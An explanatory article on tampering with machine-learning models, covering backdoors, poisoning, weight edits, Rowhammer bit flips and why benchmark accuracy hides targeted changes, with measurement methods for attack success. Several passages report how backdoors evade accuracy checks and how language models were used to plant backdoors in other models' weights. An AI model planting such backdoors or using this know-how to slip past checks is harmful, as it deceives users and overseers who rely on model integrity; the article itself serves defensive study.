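# How tampering changes a machine-learning model's integrity and accuracy, and how the damage is measured

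## What a model is, and what it means to alter one

Model tampering is the unauthorized alteration of a machine-learning model or of the software around it. It can happen after training, while the model is in storage, or while a provider is running it for users. Some alterations damage a model so badly that any user notices within minutes. Others change its answers on a few inputs an attacker chose in advance and hardly affect its ordinary performance. Engineers also alter models for legitimate reasons, usually to make them cheaper to run or better at a particular job, and those changes sometimes cause unintended damage. Most ways of measuring the damage compare a reference model, which is the trusted original, with an altered model, whose weights or surrounding components differ from the original for any reason.

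### A spam filter with four weights

A trained model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a set of stored numbers, its weights. A spam filter can be small enough to write out in full. Suppose it reads three facts about an email: the number of links (x₁), whether the sender is in the recipient's address book (x₂, either 1 or 0), and whether the text contains the word "orchid" (x₃, again 1 or 0). From these it computes a score:

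s = 0.8x₁ − 2.0x₂ + 0x₃ − 1.0

A simple spam filter might use four weights: 0.8 for each link, −2.0 if the sender is a friend, 0 for the word "orchid", which therefore has no effect, and a constant −1.0. These add up to a score s, and if s is above zero, the email goes to the spam folder. An email with three links from a stranger scores 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4 and counts as spam, while the same email from a friend scores −0.6 and reaches the inbox. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability of spam, about 80% for the stranger's email and 35% for the friend's.

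To find the weights, a training program runs the filter on emails that people have already labelled, measures the error on each one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), an early paper on attacks against learning systems, describes this as choosing the function f that minimizes Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that is zero when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong.

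A model can do well on its training examples by memorizing them, so developers measure it on a test set, a collection of labelled examples not used in training. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the model gets right. If the test set holds 1,000 emails, 400 of them spam, and the filter sorts 950 correctly, its accuracy is 95%. People use that figure to predict how the filter will do on future mail. The prediction assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones, which Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. An attacker can break this assumption by deliberately sending unusual emails.

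A language model works on the same principle with billions of weights. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "the" a probability of 0.02. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities, which are about −0.11 and −3.9 in this example. To write a reply, the software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question can get different answers. Testers measure a language model's accuracy on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They also use perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative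 log probability the model gives to the tokens in a sample text. A lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better.

### Two senses of integrity

The word "integrity" has two meanings in this field, and they are often confused. The first is that the model is the one its developer released. This matches the definition of *data integrity* in the computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is that nobody has altered data in an unauthorized manner in storage, in processing or in transit. The second is that the model does what it is supposed to do. NIST's definition of *system integrity* comes closest to this, since it requires a system to perform "its intended function in an unimpaired manner", but it also requires freedom from unauthorized manipulation and so combines the two meanings. They need to be separated because either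 can fail while the other holds.

Two files can differ and still hold the same model. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) presents DFloat11, a lossless compressed format for language-model weights, from which software can recover every original number exactly. The compressed file differs from the original at almost every byte, so a check that compares the two files will report a mismatch.

In a subtler case, quantization, the practice of storing weights with fewer bits, can produce different files from identical weights without any tampering. A widely used family of formats divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block and a short integer code for each weight, so that each weight is roughly scale × code. A small search picks the scale that reproduces the block with the least error. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied what happens when two people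 run this procedure on the same weights with software built under different compiler settings. Tiny rounding differences between the builds can make the search pick a different scale, so the files differ, though no user would notice. The setting that gave the same bytes on every platform they tested raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

A model can also be identical to the published version and still misbehave. Suppose the person who trained the spam filter had set the weight on "orchid" to −10 before publishing it. Any email from a stranger that includes the word would then get through, unless it contained fourteen or more links. Everyone who downloaded the filter would have a perfect copy. Its hash, a short value computed from the file, would match the published one, because a hash almost certainly changes only if the file does. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on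 AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes the same situation at full scale. Developers commonly build on models that a third party trained, and an attacker can offer one that is malicious from the start. Researchers have found that such planted behaviour can survive both the downstream user's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

A digital signature does not help here. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature establishes who produced a file, and a dishonest producer can validly sign a compromised model. Even recomputing the quantized file from its source weights, the strongest check they consider, reproduces the problem if those weights were bad.

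A looser kind of identity lies between exact sameness and good behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as a guarantee that a deployed model differs from a trusted base only by an approved class of updates, such as those that are small in total size or change only a few weights. This suits organizations that expect their models to change. But a small change can still be harmful (the "orchid" edit changes one weight), so the guarantee's value depends on which updates the policy approves.

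### Attacks on availability and attacks on integrity

Security researchers also contrast "integrity" with availability, and in this sense integrity concerns a model's behaviour. The distinction goes back to Barreno and colleagues, who used the example of an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and flags break-ins. They define an integrity attack as one in which the system lets an intrusion pass as normal traffic. In an availability attack, the system misses so many intrusions and raises so many false alarms that it becomes useless, and the administrator may switch it off.

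They also classified attacks by breadth. Either type can be targeted, aimed at one intrusion or one service, or indiscriminate. Causing a filter to wrongly reject all of one person's mail would count as a targeted availability attack in their scheme. They also distinguished attacks that interfere with training from attacks that only probe the finished system for mistakes it already makes.

Vassilev and colleagues keep the terms integrity and availability but broaden the first. They define an integrity violation as any interference that makes a system work against its intended objectives and produce the outputs the attacker wants, so it covers wrong answers in either direction. They add privacy compromise as a third goal and, for systems that generate text or images, circumventing restrictions on use as a fourth. In their account of poisoning, which is interference with training data or with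 the model itself, the range of inputs an attack affects tends to correspond to its goal. Availability attacks degrade a model on all inputs, while targeted and backdoor attacks change its output on a small set. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

The spam filter can show both kinds of attack. If an attacker changes the constant from −1.0 to 10, every email scores above zero unless something else lowers its score a lot. The friend's email with no links scores 8. Everything goes to the spam folder, and accuracy drops from 95% to 40%, the share of the test set that is spam. This is an availability attack, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary monitoring of accuracy and similar metrics will usually catch such attacks. If the attacker instead sets the weight on "orchid" to −10, the result is an integrity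 attack with "orchid" as its trigger. According to the NIST glossary, a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the planted behaviour would disturb normal results and make users suspicious. If no email in the test set mentions orchids, accuracy stays at exactly 95%. Researchers therefore measure the planted behaviour separately from clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger.

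Some integrity attacks leave the model's weights as the developer released them. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input instead, for instance by adjusting an image until a classifier mislabels it. This exploits a weakness the reference model already has, whereas tampering introduces a new one.

### Kinds of alteration

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, typically shifting many weights by small amounts. It is the usual way to adapt a model to a task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe before, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in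 AI Governance* (2026) describes adaptations that leave the original weights unchanged and live in a separate module, which an operator can attach to the base model and later detach.

A direct weight edit replaces selected weights with new values, without further training. The "orchid" change is an edit of a single weight.

A bit flip changes one binary digit of a stored weight, through a hardware fault or a deliberate attack on memory. The effect depends heavily on which digit changes. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last digit of 0.8 moves the weight by about 0.00000006, flipping the sign digit turns it into −0.8, and flipping the leading digit of the exponent turns it into a 39-digit number. Models on small devices are also exposed to physical attack, since an attacker may be able to hold the hardware. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026)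 summarizes an earlier survey of machine learning on microcontrollers that lists fault injection alongside the copying or rewriting of memory.

Quantization and pruning both save memory and computation. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values, and pruning removes what *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) calls "redundant or low-importance components". Rounding the filter's weights to whole numbers turns 0.8 into 1 and leaves the others unchanged. This changes the score of every email with a link in it, but none of the verdicts. An email from a stranger still needs two links to land in the spam folder, and one from a friend still needs four. In larger models, rounding usually changes some verdicts. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which covers checking models that vendors host, notes that quantization can change observable behaviour without any malicious intent.

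Substitution replaces the whole model with another. A hosting company might serve a cheaper model than the customer asked for. According to the same paper, the reply can still carry the requested model's name, because the company controls that label.

Other alterations change what surrounds the model file without changing the file itself. Most language models run behind a system prompt, a set of instructions that the application's developer places before the user's text, and new instructions can change the answers as much as new weights would. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and the chat template arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. Liu and Tsai count both among the parts that determine what a user actually runs. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are also outside the model, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who has a copy of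 the model. Someone can also modify the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer, without changing any stored weights.

A downloadable model often reaches its users after different people have modified and redistributed it many times, which makes it hard to establish who introduced a fault. The type of alteration also says little about why someone made it, since the same fine-tuning method can be used to teach a model medical vocabulary or to plant a backdoor.

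### What a checker can see

How much someone can learn about an alteration depends on their access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about a system, from those with full knowledge to those who can only send it queries. People who check models have a similar range of access.

A checker who has the model's files, such as someone who has downloaded them to their own machine, can compare them with the reference copy, inspect individual weights, and run the model on any input as often as needed. When another company serves the model, checking the published files is not enough, because the company may be running different ones.

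Some hosted services return the log probabilities of possible next tokens along with a model's answer. Alterations much too small to change any answer can still change these probabilities, so a checker can use them to look for slight changes to the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tests this idea on 58 altered variants of each of five models, 290 in all. The most lightly altered variants had been fine-tuned for a single step on one example or had lost about one weight in a thousand.

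A checker with access only to a model's answers sees just the text or label it returns, as most users of a chatbot or spam filter do. In the case of the rounded filter, a checker with the files can see the change from 0.8 to 1, and one with the probabilities can see the stranger's email with three links move from 80% to 88%. A checker with only the answers can't detect the change with any number of queries, because the original and rounded filters give the same label to every possible email.

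## Why overall accuracy can stay the same after a targeted change

Unlike the rounding, the "orchid" edit changes some of the spam filter's verdicts, yet the filter's accuracy on the test emails stays at 95%. This happens because of how testers calculate accuracy, and it can happen with models of any size.

### The averaging argument

Accuracy is the average of the marks on a test, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An alteration can move this average only through questions whose marks change. If it affects a share p of the test questions and leaves the rest alone, then

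change in accuracy = p × (new accuracy on the affected questions − old accuracy on them)

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so accuracy cannot change by more than p. It usually changes by less, because the model already got some of the affected questions wrong and an alteration can also turn wrong answers into right ones. If the alteration affects no test questions, p is zero and accuracy stays the same.

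Suppose a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, an accuracy of 90.00%. Someone then alters it so that it gets 8 more questions wrong, and accuracy falls to 89.92%. Whether a checker would notice depends on the standard error, which describes how much the accuracy would typically vary if the checker drew a different 10,000 questions from the same source. For accuracy A on n questions, the standard error is √(A(1 − A)/n). Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, nearly four times the fall. A checker who knows only that the model should score about 90% would have no reason to suspect tampering. The test would need about 560,000 questions for a fall of 0.08 points to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. A checker who can run both models on the same questions has a better chance of detecting the change, because comparing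 their answers question by question removes the variation that comes from drawing different questions.

A random test may also miss the affected inputs. If the alteration affects one input in 1,000, the chance that n random questions include none of them is 0.999ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of including at least one. One extra wrong answer would then lower accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points. If the alteration affects one input in a million, the tester needs about three million questions for the same chance.

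The share p describes the test set and can be very different in actual use. No test email mentions orchids, but once spammers learn of the edit, they can put the word in every message they send. If they all did so, the filter would let through practically all the spam, and its accuracy in use would fall to 60% at best, the share of mail that is legitimate. The 95% figure would still be correct for the old test set, but it would no longer predict accuracy in use, because spammers would control how often the trigger appears.

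### A tampered training run

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmark results with and without a targeted manipulation in outsourced training, where a model's owner pays another company to train it and that company may depart from the agreed procedure. The researchers trained each of two models twice on the same 10,000-step schedule, once honestly and once with interference aimed at ten chosen samples. For each sample, the interference used 100 of the steps to try to make the finished model give a particular wrong answer, and it succeeded on all ten samples for both models.

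Su and colleagues tested ResNet-152, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Its accuracy was 93.14% after untampered training and 93.06% after the interference. That difference of 0.08 points is eight images in the standard test set of 10,000, and it is smaller than the standard error of about 0.25 points. The right label was among the model's top five guesses equally often in both versions. They also tested Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights. Its accuracy at predicting single tokens rose by 0.024 points, to 91.358%, while its rate of matching whole sequences fell by half a point, to 4.0%, the largest change in any benchmark figure. Su and colleagues conclude that benchmark results are too coarse to expose this kind of manipulation reliably.

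This result matches what the averaging argument would have predicted. Even if all ten targets had been in the CIFAR-10 test set, they could have moved accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. However, the comparison covers only ten targets and one pair of training runs per model. Because it compares two training runs rather than a finished model before and after an edit, the net difference of eight images could hide a larger number of changed answers that cancelled out. The choice of targets may also matter. In the paper's larger attack tests, Su and colleagues picked samples on which the model's correct first choice only narrowly beat its second, and such answers are easier to change than confident ones.

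### Earlier demonstrations, 2017 to 2024

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who hires an outside company to train a model and accepts the result if it reaches a set accuracy on test examples the company has never seen. The paper examines whether a dishonest trainer could pass this check and still plant a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues ran their first experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which a network trained without tampering reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They confirmed that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no ordinary test image could set off the backdoor. They trained 90 networks, one for each way of misreading one digit as another. On ordinary images, the error rate was at most 0.17 points higher than the untampered network's, and in some cases it was lower. On images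 with the trigger, the networks gave the planted answer at least 99.91% of the time. In another experiment, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up. That network's error rate on ordinary images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the untampered network.

In one experiment, researchers tested whether a backdoor would survive when a user adapted the model to a new task. They planted one in a classifier of US traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. On clean images, the adapted classifier was 74.9% accurate, compared with 72.7% for one adapted from a model without a backdoor. On images with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other. A user who chose between the two by clean accuracy would have picked the one with the backdoor.

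Clean accuracy did fall when Gu and colleagues made the backdoor stronger. In the strongest version, accuracy fell to 30.8% on signs with the trigger and to 59.4% on clean signs, so a user who expected about 73% on clean signs would have rejected the classifier. The averaging argument covers only the inputs that an alteration affects, and this alteration had begun to affect signs without the trigger.

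*PoisonGPT*, a 2023 blog post by Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security, describes editing GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit did no wider damage, because a toxic-language benchmark isn't designed to test knowledge of space exploration, and its result would barely change even if the model got every question on that subject wrong. The post gives figures for only this benchmark, and Mithril Security was promoting its own product for proving where models come from.

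In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false biomedical claims into four language models with between six and eight billion weights, changing about 1.1% of the weights. They tested the method on 1,025 claims. After an edit, the model gave the false statement a much higher probability than before and the true one a lower probability, even when the researchers reworded the prompt.

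To see whether the edits had harmed the models in general, the researchers measured perplexity on unrelated text and found no change. Perplexity depends on an average over all the tokens in a text, so a few tokens about one drug usually make little difference. However, a single error can affect perplexity more than it affects accuracy. A wrong answer lowers an accuracy score by at most one mark, but the log probability of a token has no lower limit, so a single token to which the model assigns a probability near zero can raise perplexity noticeably.

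Another experiment by Han and colleagues shows how much the choice of test matters. They wrote 1,048 false statements, each tied to a question from the US medical licensing exam, and used them to alter Llama-3 8B. On the exam questions, the altered model's answers differed from the original's 36.0% of the time. Some of the changed answers may already have been wrong, so accuracy need not have fallen by 36 points. But this time the test covered the same material as the false statements, so p was large and the change was easy to see.

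### Bad medical advice and good exam results

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) made broader changes to OpenAI's GPT-4o than altering a single fact. They fine-tuned it on patient notes paired with harmful advice about vaccination, drug combinations or diagnostic tests and, for comparison, on notes paired with proper advice. The model trained to discourage vaccination recommended it for 20.4% of patients, compared with 99.5% for its properly trained counterpart. The model trained on dangerous drug combinations suggested them in 60.2% of cases, compared with 0.5% for its counterpart.

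They then tested all six models on three public benchmarks of medical questions. Each cell in the table shows the percentage accuracy of the properly trained model, followed by that of the model trained on harmful advice.

| Subject of the advice | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.93 → 78.87 | 73.58 → 69.88 | 64.30 → 62.30 |
| Drug combinations | 80.83 → 80.20 | 73.06 → 71.72 | 67.70 → 61.20 |
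| Diagnostic tests | 80.20 → 81.46 | 72.36 → 72.70 | 61.60 → 64.30 |

Yang and colleagues describe the two groups of models as performing at the same level, but their standard errors make that doubtful for two of the three subjects. The standard error of a difference between two independent figures is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This is about 1.0 point for the vaccination models on MedMCQA, so the fall of 3.7 points is nearly four standard errors. The drug model's fall of 6.5 points on PubMedQA is about three standard errors. Differences that large would be unusual by chance, even among nine comparisons. The diagnostic-test model, however, did slightly better than its counterpart on all three benchmarks, although it recommended ultrasound scans for 97% of patients and its counterpart for 49.5%.

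Tampering would be harder to detect in practice than these calculations suggest. Yang and colleagues could compare each altered model with one trained the same way on proper advice, but a hospital that buys a fine-tuned model usually has no such model for comparison. The three properly trained models ranged from 61.6% to 67.7% on PubMedQA, so the drug model's 61.2% would hardly have stood out. The vaccination model's 69.88% on MedMCQA was clearly below the proper models' range of 72.4% to 73.6%. Someone who noticed this might still have blamed clumsy fine-tuning, because a drop of under four points on a general exam doesn't reveal that recommendations for one kind of treatment have fallen by 79 points.

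### Bit flips

Because overall accuracy is an average over inputs, a change that affects few inputs can lower it only slightly. That limit does not apply to a change to few weights, because a single weight can affect every answer a model gives. The clearest cases come from attacks on computer memory. Memory chips store each binary digit as an electric charge, and rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of a chip can drain charge from the row next to it and flip digits there, an effect called Rowhammer.

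Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce such flips on a separate graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a common workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and tested the effect of four flips on five image classifiers. For each pair of flip and classifier, they ran 50 trials, each time flipping a bit in a different randomly chosen weight, and reported the worst result.

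Here too, the effect depended on which digit changed. The classifiers stored each weight in 16 binary digits: one for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and ten for the mantissa, which sets its precise value. Two of the flips changed the leading digit of the exponent. The average accuracy of the five classifiers fell from 71.26% to below 0.1%, about what random guessing would achieve among the 1,000 categories they were trained to recognize. Turning that digit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. A number that large outweighs the others the network adds to it for almost every image, so p in the averaging argument is close to 1.

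The other two flips hit the mantissa and changed a weight by about 6% at most. Average accuracy afterwards was 71.24% for both, and no classifier lost more than 0.08 points. Both flips happened to land in harmless positions. They show that a model's weights can be damaged with almost no change in accuracy, but they are not examples of a successful targeted attack, because nobody had planted anything. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attackers used bit flips to insert backdoors.

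Even flipping the leading digit of a weight's exponent does not always cause serious damage. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only about half of all weights were vulnerable to this flip in a simulation.

Flipping signs gives similarly uneven results. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) lists the share of their accuracy that image classifiers lost after one to ten sign flips. AlexNet, an early network, lost no measurable accuracy after one flip and about half after ten. EfficientNet-B2 lost 6.7% after one and 99.2% after two. The damage did not always grow with the number of flips. EfficientNet-B4 lost 99.9% of its accuracy with seven and 9.2% with eight. The number of altered digits is therefore a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. Han and colleagues changed over 1% of a model's weights with no effect on perplexity, while changing a single digit ruined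 the classifiers on the A6000.

A short accuracy test can rule out a collapse, because a hundred random test images are enough to tell a classifier that gets 71% right from one that gets almost nothing right. The threat has grown since 2025. Lin and colleagues ran their attack with the processor's error-correcting memory switched off, and they recommended turning it on because it repairs single flipped bits. *GPUThor* (2026) describes attacks on graphics processors that caused up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier ones, and it concludes that error correction is no longer a secure defence.

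### Accuracy by class or topic

Averaging over a whole test set dilutes a local change, so one remedy is to calculate accuracy for smaller groups of questions. If all the affected questions belong to a group that makes up a share g of the test, the group's accuracy changes by 1/g times as much as overall accuracy. Suppose the eight new errors in the worked example all concern vaccines, and 100 of the 10,000 questions are about vaccines. Accuracy on that topic falls by 8 points, from 90% to 82%, while overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points. Results for smaller groups are also noisier, with a standard error of 3 points for 100 questions, but the fall is still 2.7 standard errors, ten times as many as for the whole test.

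Gu and colleagues give a breakdown of this kind for three traffic-sign classifiers they trained. Each had a different trigger, a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower about the size of a sticky note. Each classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing its trigger as speed-limit signs. The table gives their clean accuracy in per cent.

| Type of sign | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
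|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed limit | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |

The flower classifier had slightly higher overall accuracy than the honest one. Its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 3.6 points lower, but a gain on warning signs offset the loss. The bomb classifier lost 12 points on speed-limit signs and only 2.9 overall. The averages in the table are consistent with a test set in which about 22% of the signs were speed-limit signs, so the loss on that class accounts for most of the overall fall. The paper gives no standard errors, and each column comes from a single classifier, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But speed-limit accuracy fell in all three cases. It also fell, to 83.2%, in another classifier that Gu and colleagues trained to give a random wrong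 label to any sign with a trigger.

The damage was in the class that the backdoor assigned to altered stop signs. A checker worried about road safety would probably have looked at the stop-sign class first, because missing a stop sign is dangerous. Accuracy on that class was 1.3 points lower than the honest model's in the bomb classifier and 0.2 points higher in the flower classifier, and neither difference would have caused alarm. With only three classes, a checker can look at the accuracy of each one.

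The same breakdown would not have revealed the backdoor in the handwritten-digit network that classified each triggered digit as the next one up. On ordinary images, the error rate rose slightly for some digits and fell slightly for others, but never by more than 0.2 percentage points, or about two images. The backdoor applied to all ten digits equally, so sorting the images by digit could not isolate it.

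A general-purpose language model has no short list of classes to inspect. Suppose the 10,000 questions cover 100 topics with 100 questions each, and a tester knows only that the model normally gets about 90% right on every topic. About one of the 100 topics will score 82% or lower by chance, and the real drop in accuracy on vaccines would look the same. Asking more questions about each low-scoring topic would distinguish a real drop from chance, but the tester can also sort the same questions by language, length, date or the kind of person they mention, and each new sorting produces more low scores to follow up. If the alteration depends on a word like "orchid", its errors may be spread across many topics. Eight errors in eight different topics would lower each topic's score by one point, well within the normal variation.

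Grouping test examples also can't reveal a change on inputs that the test set lacks. The edited spam filter's test set, for example, contains no email that mentions orchids. A group can also be too broad to show the change clearly. An edit to one fact about the moon landing might affect only one question in a hundred, even within a set about space exploration.

Accuracy for a group is therefore most useful when the checker already suspects a particular problem. Someone who wondered about vaccination advice could have tested Yang and colleagues' altered model on a few dozen patient notes and seen the problem, since it recommended vaccination for one patient in five, while the properly trained model recommended it for nearly all. The researchers in these experiments knew where to look because they had altered the models themselves. They could build a set of inputs containing the trigger or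 the edited fact, then report both the clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of those inputs that produced the planted behaviour.

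## Measuring whether a planted behaviour works

For a classifier, researchers usually calculate the attack success rate without the inputs that already belong to the target class, the class that the attacker wants the model to choose. When a model puts one of those inputs in the target class, it has simply given the right answer. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, follows this convention:

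attack success rate = triggered inputs from other classes that the model puts in the target class ÷ all triggered inputs from other classes

The spam filter shows why the attack success rate should exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. Its target class is legitimate mail, because the "orchid" edit lets spam into the inbox. Suppose the original filter makes 50 errors on the test set, letting through 20 of the 400 spam emails and blocking 30 of the 600 legitimate ones. A tester adds "orchid" to all 1,000 emails. The original filter ignores the word, so it still delivers 570 legitimate emails and 20 spam emails. Its attack success rate would be 59% over the whole test set, even though nobody has tampered with it, but only 5% over the 400 spam emails. After the edit, nearly all 400 get through, so the rate over spam emails is close to 100%.

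### The unaltered model's rate

The original filter scores 5% because it misses some spam whether or not the word is present. To measure what an alteration added, a tester has to run the original and the altered model on the same triggered inputs and compare their rates.

A model with no backdoor can also have a very high attack success rate when the trigger changes a large part of the input. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied backdoors triggered by a style of writing, such as that of poetry or the Bible. They trained each text classifier twice, once on clean data and once on data that planted the backdoor. In one test on hate speech, with poetry as the trigger, the attack success rate was 90.04% for the backdoored classifier and 88.55% for the clean one on the same texts. Rewriting a text as poetry can confuse a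 classifier that has no backdoor, and it can also change the meaning so much that the attacker's label becomes the correct one.

Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two rates, which is 1.5 points in this case. For a backdoor with a simpler trigger, tested on film reviews, the rate rose from 8.92% to 100%, a difference of 91 points. But if the clean model already scores 88.55%, the difference can't exceed 11.45 points, even if the backdoor works every time. A small difference may therefore mean either that the backdoor is weak or that the clean model's rate was already high, so readers need both rates to tell which.

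### Ordinary inputs

A model that gives the target answer to everything has an attack success rate of 100%. To rule this out, testers also measure clean accuracy and the false positive rate, which is the share of inputs from other classes that the model puts in the target class without the trigger.

The invented figures below describe four altered versions of a classifier with ten equally common classes. The unaltered classifier had a clean accuracy of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. All figures are percentages.

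| Altered model | Attack success rate of the original | Attack success rate after alteration | Clean accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working backdoor | 1 | 99 | 95 | 0.5 |
| Same answer to everything | 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Trigger that already fooled the original | 90 | 91 | 95 | 0.5 |
| General damage, no backdoor | 1 | 1 | 60 | 0.5 |

Someone who looked only at the attack success rate after alteration would conclude that the best backdoor is the model that gives the same answer to everything. They would also attribute a 91% success rate to the alteration, although the original model's rate was nearly as high. Clean accuracy alone would not distinguish the working backdoor from the original, since both score 95%. The false positive rate looks normal even for the model that gets 40% of ordinary inputs wrong, because its errors fall in other classes.

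### Weight edits by language models

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, November 2026) reports all four of these numbers for backdoors that language models planted by editing another model's weights. Five language models each edited three classifiers. The first classifier reads handwritten digits. The second, ResNet-18, sorts the small pictures in CIFAR-10. The third is a language model with half a billion weights that assigns news articles to one of four topics.

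The researchers compared every edited model with its original weights on the same triggered inputs. Of the 7,600 news articles in the test set, 5,700 were outside the target class. They added the trigger to 1,710 of these and used the other 3,990, without the trigger, to measure false positives. They measured clean accuracy on all 7,600 unmodified articles.

Edits by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an attack success rate of 100% on all three classifiers. The attack failed on none of the 1,710 news articles, so its true success rate on similar articles is very likely above 99.8%. The news classifier's clean accuracy fell only from 94.79% to 94.50%. In the digit classifier, Astra changed six weights, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.99%.

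The results for the picture classifier, in per cent, show why the attack success rate needs the other measures beside it.

| Editor | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.29 | 91.96 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 90.53 | 1.76 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 | 85.83 | 4.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 83.54 | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 69.47 | 24.41 |
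| Tencent Hy4 | 1.29 | 91.60 | 1.08 |

Four of the edits have a perfect attack success rate, but they did very different amounts of damage. DeepSeek's edit planted a backdoor, but the edited classifier also mistook about a quarter of ordinary pictures of other things for aeroplanes, the target class. The extra false positives amount to about 21% of the test set, enough to explain nearly all of the 22.5 points of lost accuracy. Tencent's edit preserved accuracy but did not plant a backdoor.

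On news articles, only Astra's edit worked. The other four edited models had attack success rates between 0.88% and 3.45%, compared with 0.94% for the original. Two of these failed edits still lowered clean accuracy, to 80.73% for Kimi's and 75.52% for DeepSeek's. Wang and colleagues caution that they measured the edited models they had, without a full record of repeated attempts, so the results don't show how often a language model would succeed if asked again.

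### Deciding what counts as success in free text

Wang and colleagues had the news classifier choose among four labels, so they could count its answers easily. Because most language models write free text, a tester first has to decide which replies show the planted behaviour. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) uses a different test for each task, such as checking the output for a particular label or web address.

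Some planted behaviours have no fixed wording. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. They measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose when the trigger was present. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text, and successfully backdoored models showed rises of over 200. For another backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, they could count the replies that changed language.

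Free text usually has no target class to exclude. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides the number of successes by the number of triggered inputs. This makes a comparison with untriggered inputs more important, because a model may show the behaviour on some of them anyway. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models. One of them, based on Google's Gemma-3-12B, was supposed to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. It complied with 79% of harmful requests when they included the trigger and 45% when they didn't.

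When a planted behaviour has a fixed wording, the simplest test is exact matching, which counts a reply as a success only if it contains the planted sentence word for word. This test can make a defence look much better than it is. An independent researcher re-examined two published methods for removing backdoors on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, language models with about seven billion weights each. Both models had a backdoor that made them answer every triggered request with the same one-line apology and refusal. The researcher applied each removal method and tested the models on 256 triggered prompts.

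One method switches off parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. It looked about 30% effective on Llama when measured by exact matching. But the model still refused about 99% of the prompts, and in 58 of the 256 replies it had switched to some variation on "We are sorry". The method was therefore about 1% effective.

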